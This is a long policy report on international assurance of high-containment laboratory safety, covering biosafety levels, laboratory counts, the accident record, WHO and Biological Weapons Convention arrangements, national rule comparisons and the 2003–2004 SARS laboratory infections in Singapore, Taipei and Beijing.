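# High-containment laboratory safety as a failure of assurance between states, and what it implies for AI

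## What high-containment laboratories do and why other countries have a stake in them

High-containment laboratories are buildings, or sealed parts of buildings, where scientists work with live pathogens that can kill people and may spread through the air. Health agencies use them to identify the cause of a suspicious infection, and researchers use them to study dangerous microbes and to develop vaccines, treatments and tests. This work can also start an outbreak if a worker becomes infected or a pathogen escapes through a drain or in a badly prepared parcel. People in other countries share that risk, but they have no say in how a foreign laboratory trains its staff or maintains its filters, and they usually have few ways to find out.

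Infections that begin in laboratories have crossed borders. In 1967 a shipment of monkeys carrying an unknown virus infected laboratory workers in Germany and in Belgrade; 32 people fell ill with what is now called Marburg virus disease, and seven died. Ten years later a strain of influenza from the 1950s reappeared and caused a pandemic. Researchers still dispute how that happened, but *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter by Williams, Lewis and colleagues in a book on pandemic prevention, gives a laboratory accident and an escape from a vaccine trial as the leading explanations. Some governments have a further stake in a foreign laboratory because they helped to build it, as China did in Sierra Leone in 2015 and the US defence department did in Kazakhstan from 2010.

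### The four biosafety levels

The US and many other countries grade containment on a scale from 1 to 4. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarises the American definitions. At biosafety level 1 (BSL-1), staff in coats and gloves handle well-understood microbes on an open bench. BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents that may cause disease if someone inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin. Staff must use a ventilated safety cabinet for any step that might splash or create an airborne mist. BSL-3 is for potentially lethal agents that may travel through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Staff do all the work in cabinets and may also need respirators. BSL-4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which cause life-threatening disease and usually have no vaccine or treatment. "High containment" covers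 levels 3 and 4, and "maximum containment" means level 4 alone.

Much of the engineering is already present at level 3. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so a leak draws air in. The entrance has two doors that cannot open at the same time, and waste leaves through an autoclave, a steam steriliser with one door on each side of the barrier. *High-level biocontainment laboratories* (Zoppè, 2022) describes what level 4 adds. Workers wear a one-piece suit with its own air supply, kept at a higher pressure than the room so that air blows out if the suit tears. On leaving, they take a chemical shower in the suit and then an ordinary shower without it. Exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency filters, and the laboratory decontaminates all its liquid waste. Cameras run constantly, and nobody may work alone.

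A minority of level 4 laboratories use a line of sealed cabinets instead of suits. Staff reach into the cabinets through built-in gloves, so the barrier surrounds the pathogen rather than the person. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) had data for 49 laboratories, of which 41 used suits, seven used cabinets and one used both.

Countries define and apply these levels differently. There is no single definition of maximum containment, as the King's College researchers point out, and both the physical barriers and the working practices vary. The right level for a pathogen also depends on what the laboratory does with it. For diagnostic work on the virus that causes Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a tick-borne disease, France, Germany and the United Kingdom recommend level 4, the US and South Africa allow level 3, and Turkey, Serbia and Bulgaria recommend level 2 (Garbuglia,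 Zulian and colleagues, 2026, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*). Part of the difference may be reasonable, because a laboratory can kill the virus in a sample before most kinds of test. Still, a foreign official can infer rather little about a laboratory from the label "BSL-3" alone.

The problem is worse with "BSL-3 plus", or "BSL-3 enhanced". Laboratories give themselves this label when they add precautions to level 3 for riskier work that they judge does not need level 4. The precautions may be better respirators, compulsory showers, filtered exhaust or just more training. No international guidance specifies which ones a laboratory must have, and researchers at King's College London found little or no research showing that they give enough protection. The work can be among the most worrying in biology. These laboratories mostly study highly pathogenic bird flu, but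 scientists have also used them to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and to make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or more virulent. The researchers located 57 laboratories that describe themselves this way, about four in five in urban areas.

### How many there are

There is no complete international register of these laboratories, so the King's College team compiled its own from earlier lists, institutional websites and published papers, and wrote to the laboratories to check the details. At the start of 2023 it counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, up from 59 in 23 countries in 2021. Of the 69, 51 were in operation, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the COVID-19 pandemic began, and five of those countries would be getting their first BSL-4 laboratory.

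According to GAO, BSL-4 laboratories were operating in 19 countries and Taiwan as of February 2026, and four more countries were planning or building them. The drop from 27 countries in 2023 doesn't show that laboratories closed, because the earlier count included countries that had only plans or a building site. GAO took its count from the King's College project's online map, so it isn't an independent check on the project's figures.

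Other researchers report very different totals. In a 2025 mapping published in the *Journal of Public Health*, Muluneh and colleagues identified 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, with nearly half of the BSL-3 laboratories in the US. Garbuglia and colleagues, who report those figures, also cite a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 43 BSL-4 laboratories. The counts probably differ partly because teams define a single laboratory differently. Zoppè notes that many listed sites contain two or more independent units, that a few adaptations are sometimes enough to upgrade a lower-level laboratory, and that military or commercial secrecy may hide others. It is unclear whether this explains the whole gap between 43 and 110.

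The uncertainty is greater for level 3. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* reports that a 2022 search of scientific publications by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found BSL-3 laboratories in 57 countries. That is well under half the number in the later mapping, though such a search misses any laboratory that does not publish. Even a government may not have a full list of the laboratories in its own country. In the US, registration depends on whether a laboratory holds certain listed pathogens or does certain federally funded genetic work, and CSET's *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications* concludes that some laboratories researching BSL-3 pathogens meet neither condition and are unregistered.

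The location and ownership of these laboratories also bear on why other countries worry. In the King's College data, 46 of the 62 BSL-4 sites with a known location are or will be in places where more than 50,000 people live within two and a half miles. Governments run most of the laboratories for public health, but 13 of the 66 with a known owner are primarily defence laboratories.

### What the accident record can and cannot tell

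The best published review of accidents is *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, by Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023). They searched journals, media reports and specialist databases in English, Chinese and German, and included 94 reports describing 309 infected people and eight deaths. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69 per cent of the infections. Needlestick injuries caused another 7 per cent.

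Half of the 309 infections were with one common *Salmonella* strain, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak among students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three involved pathogens in the highest risk group. That low number does not show that BSL-4 laboratories are safe, because few people handle these pathogens and so few can become infected. From the review's list, the three appear to be one Ebola infection and two with Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, both in Turkey. Turkey is one of the countries that recommend BSL-2 for diagnosing that virus, so those two infections may not have happened in BSL-4 laboratories.

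Blacksell and colleagues separately counted 16 escapes, meaning incidents in which a pathogen got past its containment, whether or not anybody fell ill. Twelve reached the outside environment. Several infected nobody, including the 2014 discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in a cold store on a US government campus. Serious releases can come from factories and drains as well as from scientists' mistakes at the bench. In the largest escape, in 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people became infected with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long-lasting fever. In 2007, damaged drainage pipes at a British research site let foot-and-mouth virus reach nearby farms. Williams and colleagues put the cost at £47 million.

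Nobody can calculate a rate from these numbers. One reason is that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. Blacksell and colleagues warn that their data may be only "the tip of the iceberg". The US accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, but it has a great many laboratories and people there publish what goes wrong, so the count doesn't show that American laboratories are the most dangerous in the world.

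Williams and colleagues explain why the record of laboratory accidents has gaps. A minor breach may infect nobody, or only people who don't notice. Those responsible for a major breach have strong reasons to conceal it, and rivals can easily make a false accusation. The record therefore consists of medium-sized accidents in relatively open countries, involving pathogens that could hardly have come from nature. Detection also depends on chance. In 2022 routine sewage monitoring in the Netherlands detected poliovirus, and investigators traced it to a laboratory worker who had no symptoms. The infection would probably have gone undetected in a town without such monitoring.

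Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, but even the number of laboratories is disputed, let alone the number of hours people work in them. Some researchers have tried to avoid the reporting problem by measuring mistakes directly. Using fluorescent tracers, they found between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, depending largely on the operator's experience, according to Garbuglia and colleagues. These studies don't measure how often an error leads to an infection. The review by Garbuglia and colleagues, from September 2026, still relies on the Blacksell figures for its worldwide count.

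### Competence, honesty and intent

A government that cannot look up another country's accident rate has to judge its laboratories in some other way, and it may have several different worries. It may doubt that the staff are competent to do dangerous work without losing control of it. It may doubt their honesty, and suspect that they would hide an accident or misdescribe their research. Or it may doubt their intent, and fear that the work is for weapons. Specialists capture part of this difference by distinguishing biosafety, which concerns accidents, from biosecurity, which concerns theft, misuse and deliberate release. But honesty has to be considered separately, because a laboratory with excellent security may still lie about its work.

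Each doubt calls for different evidence. To judge competence, an outsider would want to see airflow tests, maintenance and training records and the log of near misses, and to watch people at work. Evidence that lets an outsider judge whether an organisation can do dangerous work safely is called competence assurance. It does not establish intent, since a well-run weapons laboratory could pass a safety audit. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, lets states keep dangerous pathogens if their type and quantity fit a peaceful purpose. To judge intent, an outsider therefore needs to know what a laboratory holds, how much of it, who funds the work and what the research is for. Honesty is harder to observe directly, and outsiders can test it only by comparing what a laboratory has told them with something it does not control, such as a patient's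 blood sample or a record that somebody else kept.

The doubts are easy to confuse. To a foreign government, a director who withholds an incident log to avoid embarrassment can look much like one who is hiding a weapons programme. Sometimes more than one doubt is justified. In 1979 a fault in the exhaust system of a spray dryer released anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Better maintenance might have saved them, but there would still have been the question of why the Soviet military was drying anthrax.

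Governments can draw on four sources of evidence: standards, declarations, inspections and investigations. Standards set out what a competent laboratory does. The main international standard for managing biological risk, ISO 35001, dates from 2019 and covers risk assessment, training and incident records. A published standard, or a national law that resembles it, is evidence only of what should happen. GAO compared the biosafety documents of ten G20 members with American ones but did not examine enforcement. The evidence is stronger when a separate body accredits the laboratory, formally finding that it meets the standard.

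Declarations are statements by a government about its own laboratories and their work. Members of the BWC have agreed to exchange them every year. The declarations are supposed to list BSL-4 laboratories but need not list those that call themselves BSL-3 plus. A declaration can ease suspicion about intent, and it gives other governments a claim they can later check. It is weak evidence of competence, because a careless laboratory can fill in the form as well as a careful one.

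In an inspection, outsiders visit the site to check facilities, records and staff against an agreed protocol. Since most known accidents come from how people work, inspections provide the most direct evidence of competence that a foreign government can hope for, although inspectors see only what happens during their visit in the rooms that the protocol opens to them. Inspections also require the host's consent, and a host with military or commercial secrets may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

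Investigations take place after something has gone wrong or someone suspects it has. They can establish what failed and whether the laboratory told the truth about it. They are the hardest to arrange because the people under suspicion hold the samples and records. Williams and colleagues stress that an investigation has to be timely and unimpeded. During a delay, staff leave, samples degrade and people settle on one version of events. If no outsider inspected the laboratory beforehand, investigators will have little to compare its account with.

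## The international rules that apply to BSL-4 laboratories

Several international standards apply to BSL-4 laboratories, but nearly all are voluntary. No international body checks whether laboratories follow them, except in a few special cases such as the two laboratories that hold smallpox virus. The Global BioLabs team at King's College London found few legally binding requirements for biosafety, biosecurity or dual-use research (peaceful work whose results someone could also use to cause harm), and even fewer ways to enforce them.

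### Guidance and standards that laboratories can adopt

WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* is the nearest thing to a shared technical reference. The King's College researchers used its criteria to decide which laboratories to count as BSL-4. WHO published the fourth edition in 2020, and people had downloaded about 350,000 copies by January 2025, according to WHO's *Progress reports* (2025). The manual promotes a risk-based approach, in which staff assess what could go wrong in a particular procedure and choose precautions to match. This saves money because laboratories don't have to buy protection their work doesn't require. It also makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. Two laboratories can both follow the manual with quite different equipment, so a visitor has to judge whether each risk assessment was sound instead of working through a checklist. The manual is not binding, and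 WHO does not routinely inspect laboratories against it.

In June 2024 WHO added a companion volume on laboratory biosecurity, which is also only guidance. It covers cyber-security and the genetic engineering of pathogens as well as physical theft, and it includes a model for national regulation.

ISO 35001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, mainly covers management and doesn't require any particular filter or suit. Senior managers at a laboratory that adopts it must provide enough money and staff, set and explain a safety policy, train people and state what performance they expect. After an incident, the laboratory must find the cause and correct it to prevent a recurrence. All this leaves records that a regulator or another outsider can audit, and these are probably the most valuable part for competence assurance. A foreign expert who reads several years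 of incident reports and corrections can learn a good deal about how a laboratory deals with its own mistakes.

ISO designs its standards so that an outside body can confirm compliance, but no international arrangement exists for doing this with ISO 35001. National regulators could do it, but the King's College team argues that their findings would do little to convince other countries, especially if the regulator's own country had no record of openness. The team suggests giving the task to the International Experts Group of Biosafety and Biosecurity Regulators, an informal body in which regulators from 11 countries compare their methods.

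Few laboratories seem to have adopted ISO 35001. In RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), the epidemiologist Adejare Atanda writes that none of the dozens of laboratories in the Global BioLabs data has "signed" the standard. It is unclear exactly what he counted, because laboratories adopt a standard or get certified to it rather than sign it. Some may follow it without announcing it.

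### What states have agreed through WHO

WHO's member states have passed two main resolutions on laboratory safety at their yearly meeting, the World Health Assembly. Both are recommendations with no legal force. They passed the first, WHA58.29, in 2005 after a series of laboratory infections with the SARS virus. In it, they recognised that laboratories handling the most dangerous microbes and toxins urgently needed stringent containment. The second, WHA77.7, builds on the first and gives much more attention to biosecurity and new technology. The Assembly passed it without a vote on 31 May 2024, according to the International Federation of Biosafety Associations.

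WHA77.7 is broad. The text that WHO's Executive Board sent to the Assembly, printed in *Extracts from document EB154/2024/REC/1 for consideration by the Seventy-seventh World Health Assembly* (2024), covers national strategies, laws, training, incident management systems, and the sharing of information about laboratories and accidents. It also mentions private companies and drug manufacturers as possible sources of a release. But nearly every request has a qualifier. Governments are to act "in accordance with national context and priorities" and to bring their laws into line with international standards "as appropriate", and WHO may give technical help only to countries that ask for it.

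The resolution also asks WHO's Director-General to convene discussions on "consensus-based baselines" for assessing laboratories objectively and for reporting incidents. Foreign governments could measure a laboratory against an agreed baseline. The request implies that none existed in 2024, and when WHO surveyed its members after the resolution passed, they named the lack of harmonised standards as one of their main difficulties. WHO has to report on progress in 2026, 2028 and 2030, starting at the May 2026 Assembly. WHO's staff prepare these reports for member states, and nobody visits a laboratory to do so.

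The International Health Regulations legally oblige states to notify WHO of outbreaks that could spread internationally and to build the capacity to respond. The duty to notify would presumably cover an outbreak that began in a laboratory. It is less clear whether it covers an accident that has not yet made anybody ill, and RAND proposes a separate, mandatory system for reporting laboratory accidents. WHO monitors the Regulations through yearly self-assessments by governments and through Joint External Evaluations, in which independent experts assess a country that has volunteered. Laboratory biosafety and biosecurity are together one of the 19 subjects in an evaluation, and the experts assess national capacity, not individual laboratories. Still, WHO learned from these exercises of significant gaps in biosafety, especially in countries with few resources.

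States can also opt out of changes to the Regulations. The latest amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 with 11 rejections and two reservations, according to Third World Network, an international advocacy organisation.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, was an opportunity to write laboratory safety into a treaty, but RAND counts only two brief references in it to "laboratory biological risk management". Even those are not close to taking effect, since WHO (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 that its members needed more time to finish a key annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them.

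Another binding instrument, from outside the health field, is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining biological agents, and to report on how it does so. Most of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories have reported. However, the resolution deals with theft and misuse, so a laboratory could comply with every national measure under it while its staff made dangerous mistakes.

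### The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

Governments exchange their most specific information about BSL-4 laboratories through the BWC. Each member should send a set of annual declarations to the treaty's small secretariat. On Form A a government gives details of its BSL-4 laboratories or, if it has none, of its BSL-3 laboratories. On Form E it describes its laws and other measures on biosafety and laboratory biosecurity.

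A country with no BSL-4 laboratory should describe its BSL-3 laboratories on Form A, but once it opens a BSL-4 laboratory, it need describe only that and can leave out its BSL-3 plus laboratories. King's College London recommends that WHO define BSL-3 plus and that BWC members then add these laboratories to the form, with a question about whether each declared laboratory complies with ISO 35001 or an equivalent.

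Between 78 and 92 countries filed declarations each year from 2017 to 2021 under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which had 185 members by early 2023. Only about 30 countries, or 35 to 40 per cent of those that filed, made their declarations public. Other BWC members can read the rest, but scientists and journalists, who might notice an omission that a busy foreign ministry would miss, cannot. Filing was more common among the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory. Of these, 25 filed, but only nine made their declarations public.

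Published accounts differ on whether BSL-4 laboratories must be reported internationally. According to RAND, there is no such requirement, and no international body has a mandate to collect the information and provide oversight. The King's College report describes Form A as requiring the information, but later states that there is no international requirement to provide it.

The disagreement is mostly about the word "require". The BWC contains no duty to declare laboratories. Its members agreed on the declarations later, as a political commitment, and Form A requires details of BSL-4 laboratories only in the sense that a government must include them to complete the form properly. A government that files nothing does not break the treaty, and in a typical year about half the members or more file nothing. RAND is therefore right that there is no legal duty to report, but readers of its commentary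 could easily conclude that no reporting system exists. In fact, the BWC secretariat collects the declarations, although it cannot check them and has no authority over the laboratories.

### How national rules compare

International rules leave most decisions to governments, so an official who wants to know about a foreign laboratory may consult its host country's laws. The Global BioLabs team and GAO have both compared such laws, in quite different ways.

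The King's College London scorecards cover the 27 countries that had or planned BSL-4 laboratories in early 2023. Their 41 measures come largely from six international frameworks, including ISO 35001, and are worth 48 points: 20 for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and 10 for dual-use research. For most measures, a country earns one point if it has a relevant public law, regulation or similar rule. Guidance generally earns nothing. A few points depend on international participation, such as filing BWC declarations.

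Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety but only 12 scored high on biosecurity. Only Canada has a comprehensive national law on the oversight of dual-use research, and it scored 9 out of 10 in that category. The UK and the US came next with 5 each, and 22 countries had no national oversight of such research. Part of Canada's lead comes from the weighting, which gives four of the ten points for a national law. In the US, oversight depends on federal funding, so it may not cover privately funded work. China scored 18 out of 20 on biosafety and zero on dual-use research. In total, Canada had 46 points, the US 42, China 33 and Saudi Arabia 3. India, which was operating two BSL-4 laboratories and planning four more, had 11.

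The team stresses that the scores describe laws on paper. To get some idea of whether governments can apply them, the researchers combined published indexes of corruption, political stability and similar matters into two further scores, one for governance and one for stability. Countries with a higher average of the two also tended to have better laboratory laws, with a correlation of 0.61. Twelve of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories were in countries with a governance score below 50, compared with ten of the 18 that were planned or under construction. This is a reasonable cause for concern about the new laboratories, but the evidence is very indirect, because an index of corruption does not show whether a particular laboratory replaces its filters on time.

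GAO also compared the documents more closely. It took ten components from the main American biosafety manual, which is advisory. The components are risk assessment, a biosafety programme, a biosecurity programme, occupational health, emergency and incident response, institutional policies, research review, staff training, inventory management and transport. GAO broke each one into specific points, such as whether a laboratory should assess the risks before a project starts. It then searched for equivalent text in the public laws, regulations and guidelines of ten G20 members, including the African Union and the European Union. A component counted as "comparable" if a member's documents matched all or most of its points, and as "somewhat comparable" if they typically covered only parts of them.

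The table gives the results, with the King's College biosafety scores for the countries that appear in both studies.

| G20 member | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable | King's College biosafety score (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| European Union | 9 | 1 | 0 | – |
| China | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| India | 7 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mexico | 7 | 3 | 0 | – |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
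| Australia | 4 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| South Africa | 4 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| African Union | 1 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

Most members had some text on risk assessment, biosafety programmes and training. The gaps were mainly in security and record-keeping. Three members had no comparable text on a biosecurity programme, and four had none on keeping an inventory of pathogens.

GAO also looked at the extra precautions that American rules add, for nine of the ten components, for the most dangerous pathogens and research. Under these rules the government must approve people before they can handle such a pathogen, and federal inspectors may arrive without notice. Only three members had documents comparable to the American ones on most of the nine components (Canada on seven, Australia and China on six each). Five members had a mixture of comparable and somewhat comparable text for most of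 the nine, and the other two had little or nothing that matched.

China's written guidance for the highest-risk work was among the closest to the American text. It had gaps, such as no security checks on the people who handle these pathogens, but on this evidence a reader would rank China's rules above those of most other members. That does little to reassure a government that doubts how Chinese laboratories work in practice, because GAO did not examine whether any member applied or enforced its rules. It notes that a country with documents like the American ones might not follow them, and that a country with few public documents might still have careful laboratories. GAO also did not distinguish legal requirements from recommendations, or judge whether one country's approach was better than another's.

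The two studies also differ surprisingly in their results. In GAO's analysis, Japan has nothing comparable to the American components, yet it lost only one point on the King's College biosafety scorecard. GAO had set aside Japanese documents that apply only to genetically modified organisms, because the American manual covers all microbes, and it considered Japan's guidelines on high-risk pathogens separately. India does well in GAO's comparison but is near the bottom of the scorecard. The most likely reason is that GAO counted recommendations, while the King's College team mostly counted only binding rules. Officials would form quite different views of India or Japan depending on which study they relied on, and they would learn nothing from either about what happens inside a laboratory.

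Even a comparison of public documents needs some cooperation between governments. GAO sent its findings to most of the members for comment. Seven replied, but India did not. South Africa had not responded to a diplomatic note about its documents, and GAO did not send it the findings because State Department officials advised that doing so would conflict with American policy towards that country at the time. Chinese officials told GAO that two of the documents it had analysed were out of date, but too late for GAO to include the new versions. Some governments may also keep their rules for high-risk pathogens secret, in which case GAO will have underrated them.

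### Why states have not agreed to more

Sovereignty is the most obvious reason. Governments regard the safety of a laboratory on their own soil as a matter for their own regulators, and WHA77.7 reflects that view in calling for national strategies "within the capacities and priorities of each sovereign Member State". A government that accepted binding rules would also have to accept some way of checking its compliance, which could mean foreign inspectors or public criticism.

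The usual reply is that pathogens can cross borders. The same WHO text acknowledges that a release from any containment facility "may have global ramifications". States have also accepted outside scrutiny of other dangerous technologies. The King's College researchers point out that in nuclear safety, experts from other countries regularly review a state's practices through the International Atomic Energy Agency and an association of nuclear operators. Several BWC members have tried reviewing one another's compliance in a similar way. These are good precedents for reviews that a state invites, but weaker ones for inspections it cannot refuse.

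Secrecy is a harder problem. About a fifth of BSL-4 laboratories with a known owner are primarily defence laboratories, and a government may fear that visitors would learn which threats it is preparing for and where its defences are weak. Vaccine companies have similar worries about their strains and production methods. Russia's accusations against foreign laboratories and the failed attempts to add a verification system to the BWC, both discussed in a separate section below, have not made governments more willing to admit visitors.

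The existence of BSL-4 laboratories is seldom secret. Nearly every one has a website, according to King's College London, so publishing the BWC declarations would reveal little. A safety audit can also be fairly narrow. To judge whether a laboratory maintains its air system and retrains staff after a mistake, an auditor needs maintenance and training records, not research results. However, incident logs often name the pathogen and describe the procedure that went wrong, which may be too much for a defence laboratory to disclose. States could start with government public health institutions, which make up most BSL-4 laboratories and have much less to hide.

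Cost is another problem. In WHO's survey, members named limited resources in low- and middle-income countries and a lack of trained staff as key obstacles to carrying out WHA77.7. If rich countries wrote a binding standard around their own buildings and equipment, a poorer country might have to close a laboratory it needs for diagnosing outbreaks, or buy air filters with money that would save more lives elsewhere in its health system. Some of the benefit of these measures would go to people in other countries.

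This is a serious objection to detailed binding rules for all high-containment laboratories, of which there may be several thousand, but it is much less persuasive for BSL-4. Only a few dozen BSL-4 laboratories exist, and a government that builds one is already committing itself to decades of expensive maintenance. A binding rule could also require good management and honest reporting of accidents without specifying equipment, as ISO 35001 does. Donors could pay for some of the work. The Global Health Security Agenda, an informal group of more than 70 countries, already matches donors with countries that want to improve their laboratories, and the King's College team suggests using it to help poorer countries adopt ISO 35001.

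Negotiation is slow, and the organisations best placed to lead it have other priorities. WHO has nearly universal membership and far more resources than the specialist networks, but laboratory safety is a small part of its work, and any major change needs broad agreement. The regulators' group is strongly committed to laboratory safety but has no authority over anyone.

Reformers disagree about which of these to rely on. RAND would work through WHO, with the Assembly adopting mandatory accident reporting and voluntary laboratory assessments every two years. That would cover nearly every country, but it needs the consent of governments that agreed to WHA77.7 only with its qualifications. The King's College researchers also want WHO to do more, but in the meantime they would have a small group of willing countries audit one another's laboratories and invite others to join later. This could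 start much sooner, but a government whose laboratories worry its neighbours could stay out.

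## The SARS laboratory infections of 2003 and 2004

Within a year of the end of the SARS epidemic, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the disease. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus, had infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774 by 5 July 2003, when WHO announced that transmission had stopped. By then many laboratories were storing samples of the virus or growing it for research. Six people later caught it in laboratories, and it spread from one of them to seven others, according to *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* (2004). One of the 13 died. Each government let some foreign experts look into its accident, although no binding rule required it to, and none of the accidents became a lasting dispute between states.

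### Singapore, September 2003

The first patient was a 27-year-old doctoral student who was studying West Nile virus, not SARS. On 23 August 2003 he used the BSL-3 laboratory of the Environmental Health Institute, a government research centre that was also growing the SARS virus. Three days later he had a fever. He went to a general practitioner, a hospital emergency department and a Chinese physician before the hospital admitted him on 3 September, and he tested positive for SARS on 8 September. He recovered and infected nobody, although a 2026 review, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, lists 84 contacts.

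An 11-member review panel began work a week after the positive test. The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) lists Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert from WHO, as chairman, along with three other foreigners, one from WHO and two from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A junior health minister told reporters that the government wanted an external review in addition to the internal one already under way, according to Arab News' *Singapore Labs Investigated in Mystery SARS Case*. Some of the Singaporean members came from institutions whose laboratories the panel was assessing, which would have been a weakness if the four foreigners had not made the visits and conducted the interviews.

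*Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore September 2003* (Della-Porta et al., 2003) considered whether the student's infection was old and dormant, recently caught from another person, or caused by contamination in the laboratory. Blood tests showed that the infection was recent. A colleague who had been ill had no antibodies to the virus. The frozen sample that the student had handled on 23 August contained both West Nile and SARS virus, and the virus from his body closely matched the only SARS strain the institute used. The panel concluded that SARS virus had accidentally contaminated his West Nile samples. The institute's records were too poor to show whether anyone had live SARS virus in the room that day, but live virus had been there two days earlier.

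The institute mainly studied diseases carried by mosquitoes and other insects. During the epidemic it had agreed to grow SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits. Its BSL-3 laboratory had then been open for less than a year, and the safety manual had three pages on it, one of them a floor plan. The laboratory had no gauges to show whether the air pressure was low enough, and staff stored virus in a freezer outside it, in a BSL-2 area. Nobody had fully decontaminated the room since it opened, even when a worker changed an air filter with the fans running. Training was inadequate, and the institute had no central list of its virus stocks. A competent outside inspector visiting before the accident would probably have found most of these faults in a day or two.

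The government published the panel's full report on 23 September, 15 days after the positive test. The institute stopped all BSL-3 work until it had met the panel's recommendations, according to the Singapore Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003). The panel also called for a national biosafety law, yearly certification of laboratories and experienced external auditors. The environment minister, Lim Swee Say, apologised and took full responsibility on 24 September, according to AFP's *Environment chief apologises for latest Singapore SARS case* (2003).

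The panel also assessed a defence laboratory and found no significant problems. Despite the usual worries about military secrecy, the government chose to let foreigners assess the laboratory on a single visit and to publish what they found.

### Taipei, December 2003

The next person infected was a 44-year-old lieutenant-colonel who was studying how Chinese medicinal herbs affect the SARS virus in Taiwan's only BSL-4 laboratory, at a military research institute in Taipei. AP reported on 19 December that Taiwanese investigators thought he had probably caught the virus while cleaning up liquid from a torn waste bag. He seems to have assumed that the virus in the liquid was no longer infectious. Inspectors found traces of the virus on a light switch and the handle of a spray bottle. These findings were preliminary, and other accounts differ. Taipei Times (2003) reported that he had handled equipment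 without protective clothing on 5 December, a day earlier than in the investigators' account.

The officer flew to Singapore for a conference on 7 December and developed a fever on the evening of his return, 10 December. He stayed at home for six days. His father said that the officer had suspected SARS early on but did not want to cause panic or disgrace Taiwan, and that he went to hospital only after his father threatened to kill himself.

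The government acted much faster than its employee had. The hospital suspected SARS on the evening of 16 December, and a second laboratory confirmed it about six hours after the hospital's own positive test. The health department announced the case that day, in a statement that the CDC reprinted in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (2003). The department also suspended all research that involved growing the virus. Singapore's health ministry learned of the case the same day and prepared home quarantine orders for 70 people who had met the officer, while telling the public that there was no cause for alarm, according to its *New Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) Case In Taiwan* (2003). The officer recovered, and nobody else fell ill.

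Foreign experts played a smaller part than in Singapore and arrived later. WHO offered help and came in early January 2004, and in February Taiwan invited American and Japanese experts to inspect the laboratories that worked on SARS. The BSL-4 laboratory and two BSL-3 laboratories reopened between April and June, after making the changes that the Taiwanese and foreign experts had recommended. This account comes from *九十三年國內生物安全第三等級以上實驗室管理實務*, a review by the Taiwanese health officials 吳, 柯 and colleagues of how Taiwan managed its high-containment laboratories in 2004. The investigators did not publicly blame the officer. They said that his workload had been very heavy and that few people were willing to handle such a virus.

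### Beijing, spring 2004

WHO issued new safety guidelines for handling the SARS virus on 18 December 2003, the day after Taiwan announced its case. Less than two months later, two workers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing, part of the Chinese Center for Disease Control, fell ill with what was probably SARS. Investigators discovered the infections only months later, when they found antibodies in the workers' blood.

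The outbreak that people noticed began with a 26-year-old postgraduate student at the same institute, who fell ill on 25 March. Liang, Zhao and colleagues, most of them Beijing health officials, traced its spread in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2006). The student infected her mother, who was looking after her and later died, and a nurse at a Beijing hospital. The nurse infected her own parents, her aunt and two patients on her ward. A second researcher at the institute fell ill on 17 April, and investigators found no close contact between him and the student. The outbreak had nine patients in all, or 11 counting the two from February.

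Doctors took about four weeks to diagnose the student. They treated the nurse for an ordinary lung infection and then suspected tuberculosis. By the time anyone suspected SARS, staff at seven hospitals had seen patients in open wards, and the two patients in Anhui province had travelled long distances by train, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). The nurse tested positive on 21 April. China's health ministry notified WHO on 22 April, and the authorities closed the institute on 23 April. They then quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui. Nobody fell ill after 19 April.

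The health ministry asked WHO to send a team. A WHO spokesman said China had promised it full access, including permission to test surfaces, interview staff and read documents, as Genome Biology (2004) reported. WHO and Chinese investigators entered the institute together on 30 April and again on 4 May. The Chinese investigators took the samples, but a WHO-affiliated laboratory in Hong Kong also analysed them, and a Hong Kong laboratory confirmed the diagnoses. A panel of seven Chinese experts ran the inquiry with WHO's support, whereas a WHO expert had led the panel in Singapore. Some of the seven came from the Chinese Center for Disease Control, the institute's parent body.

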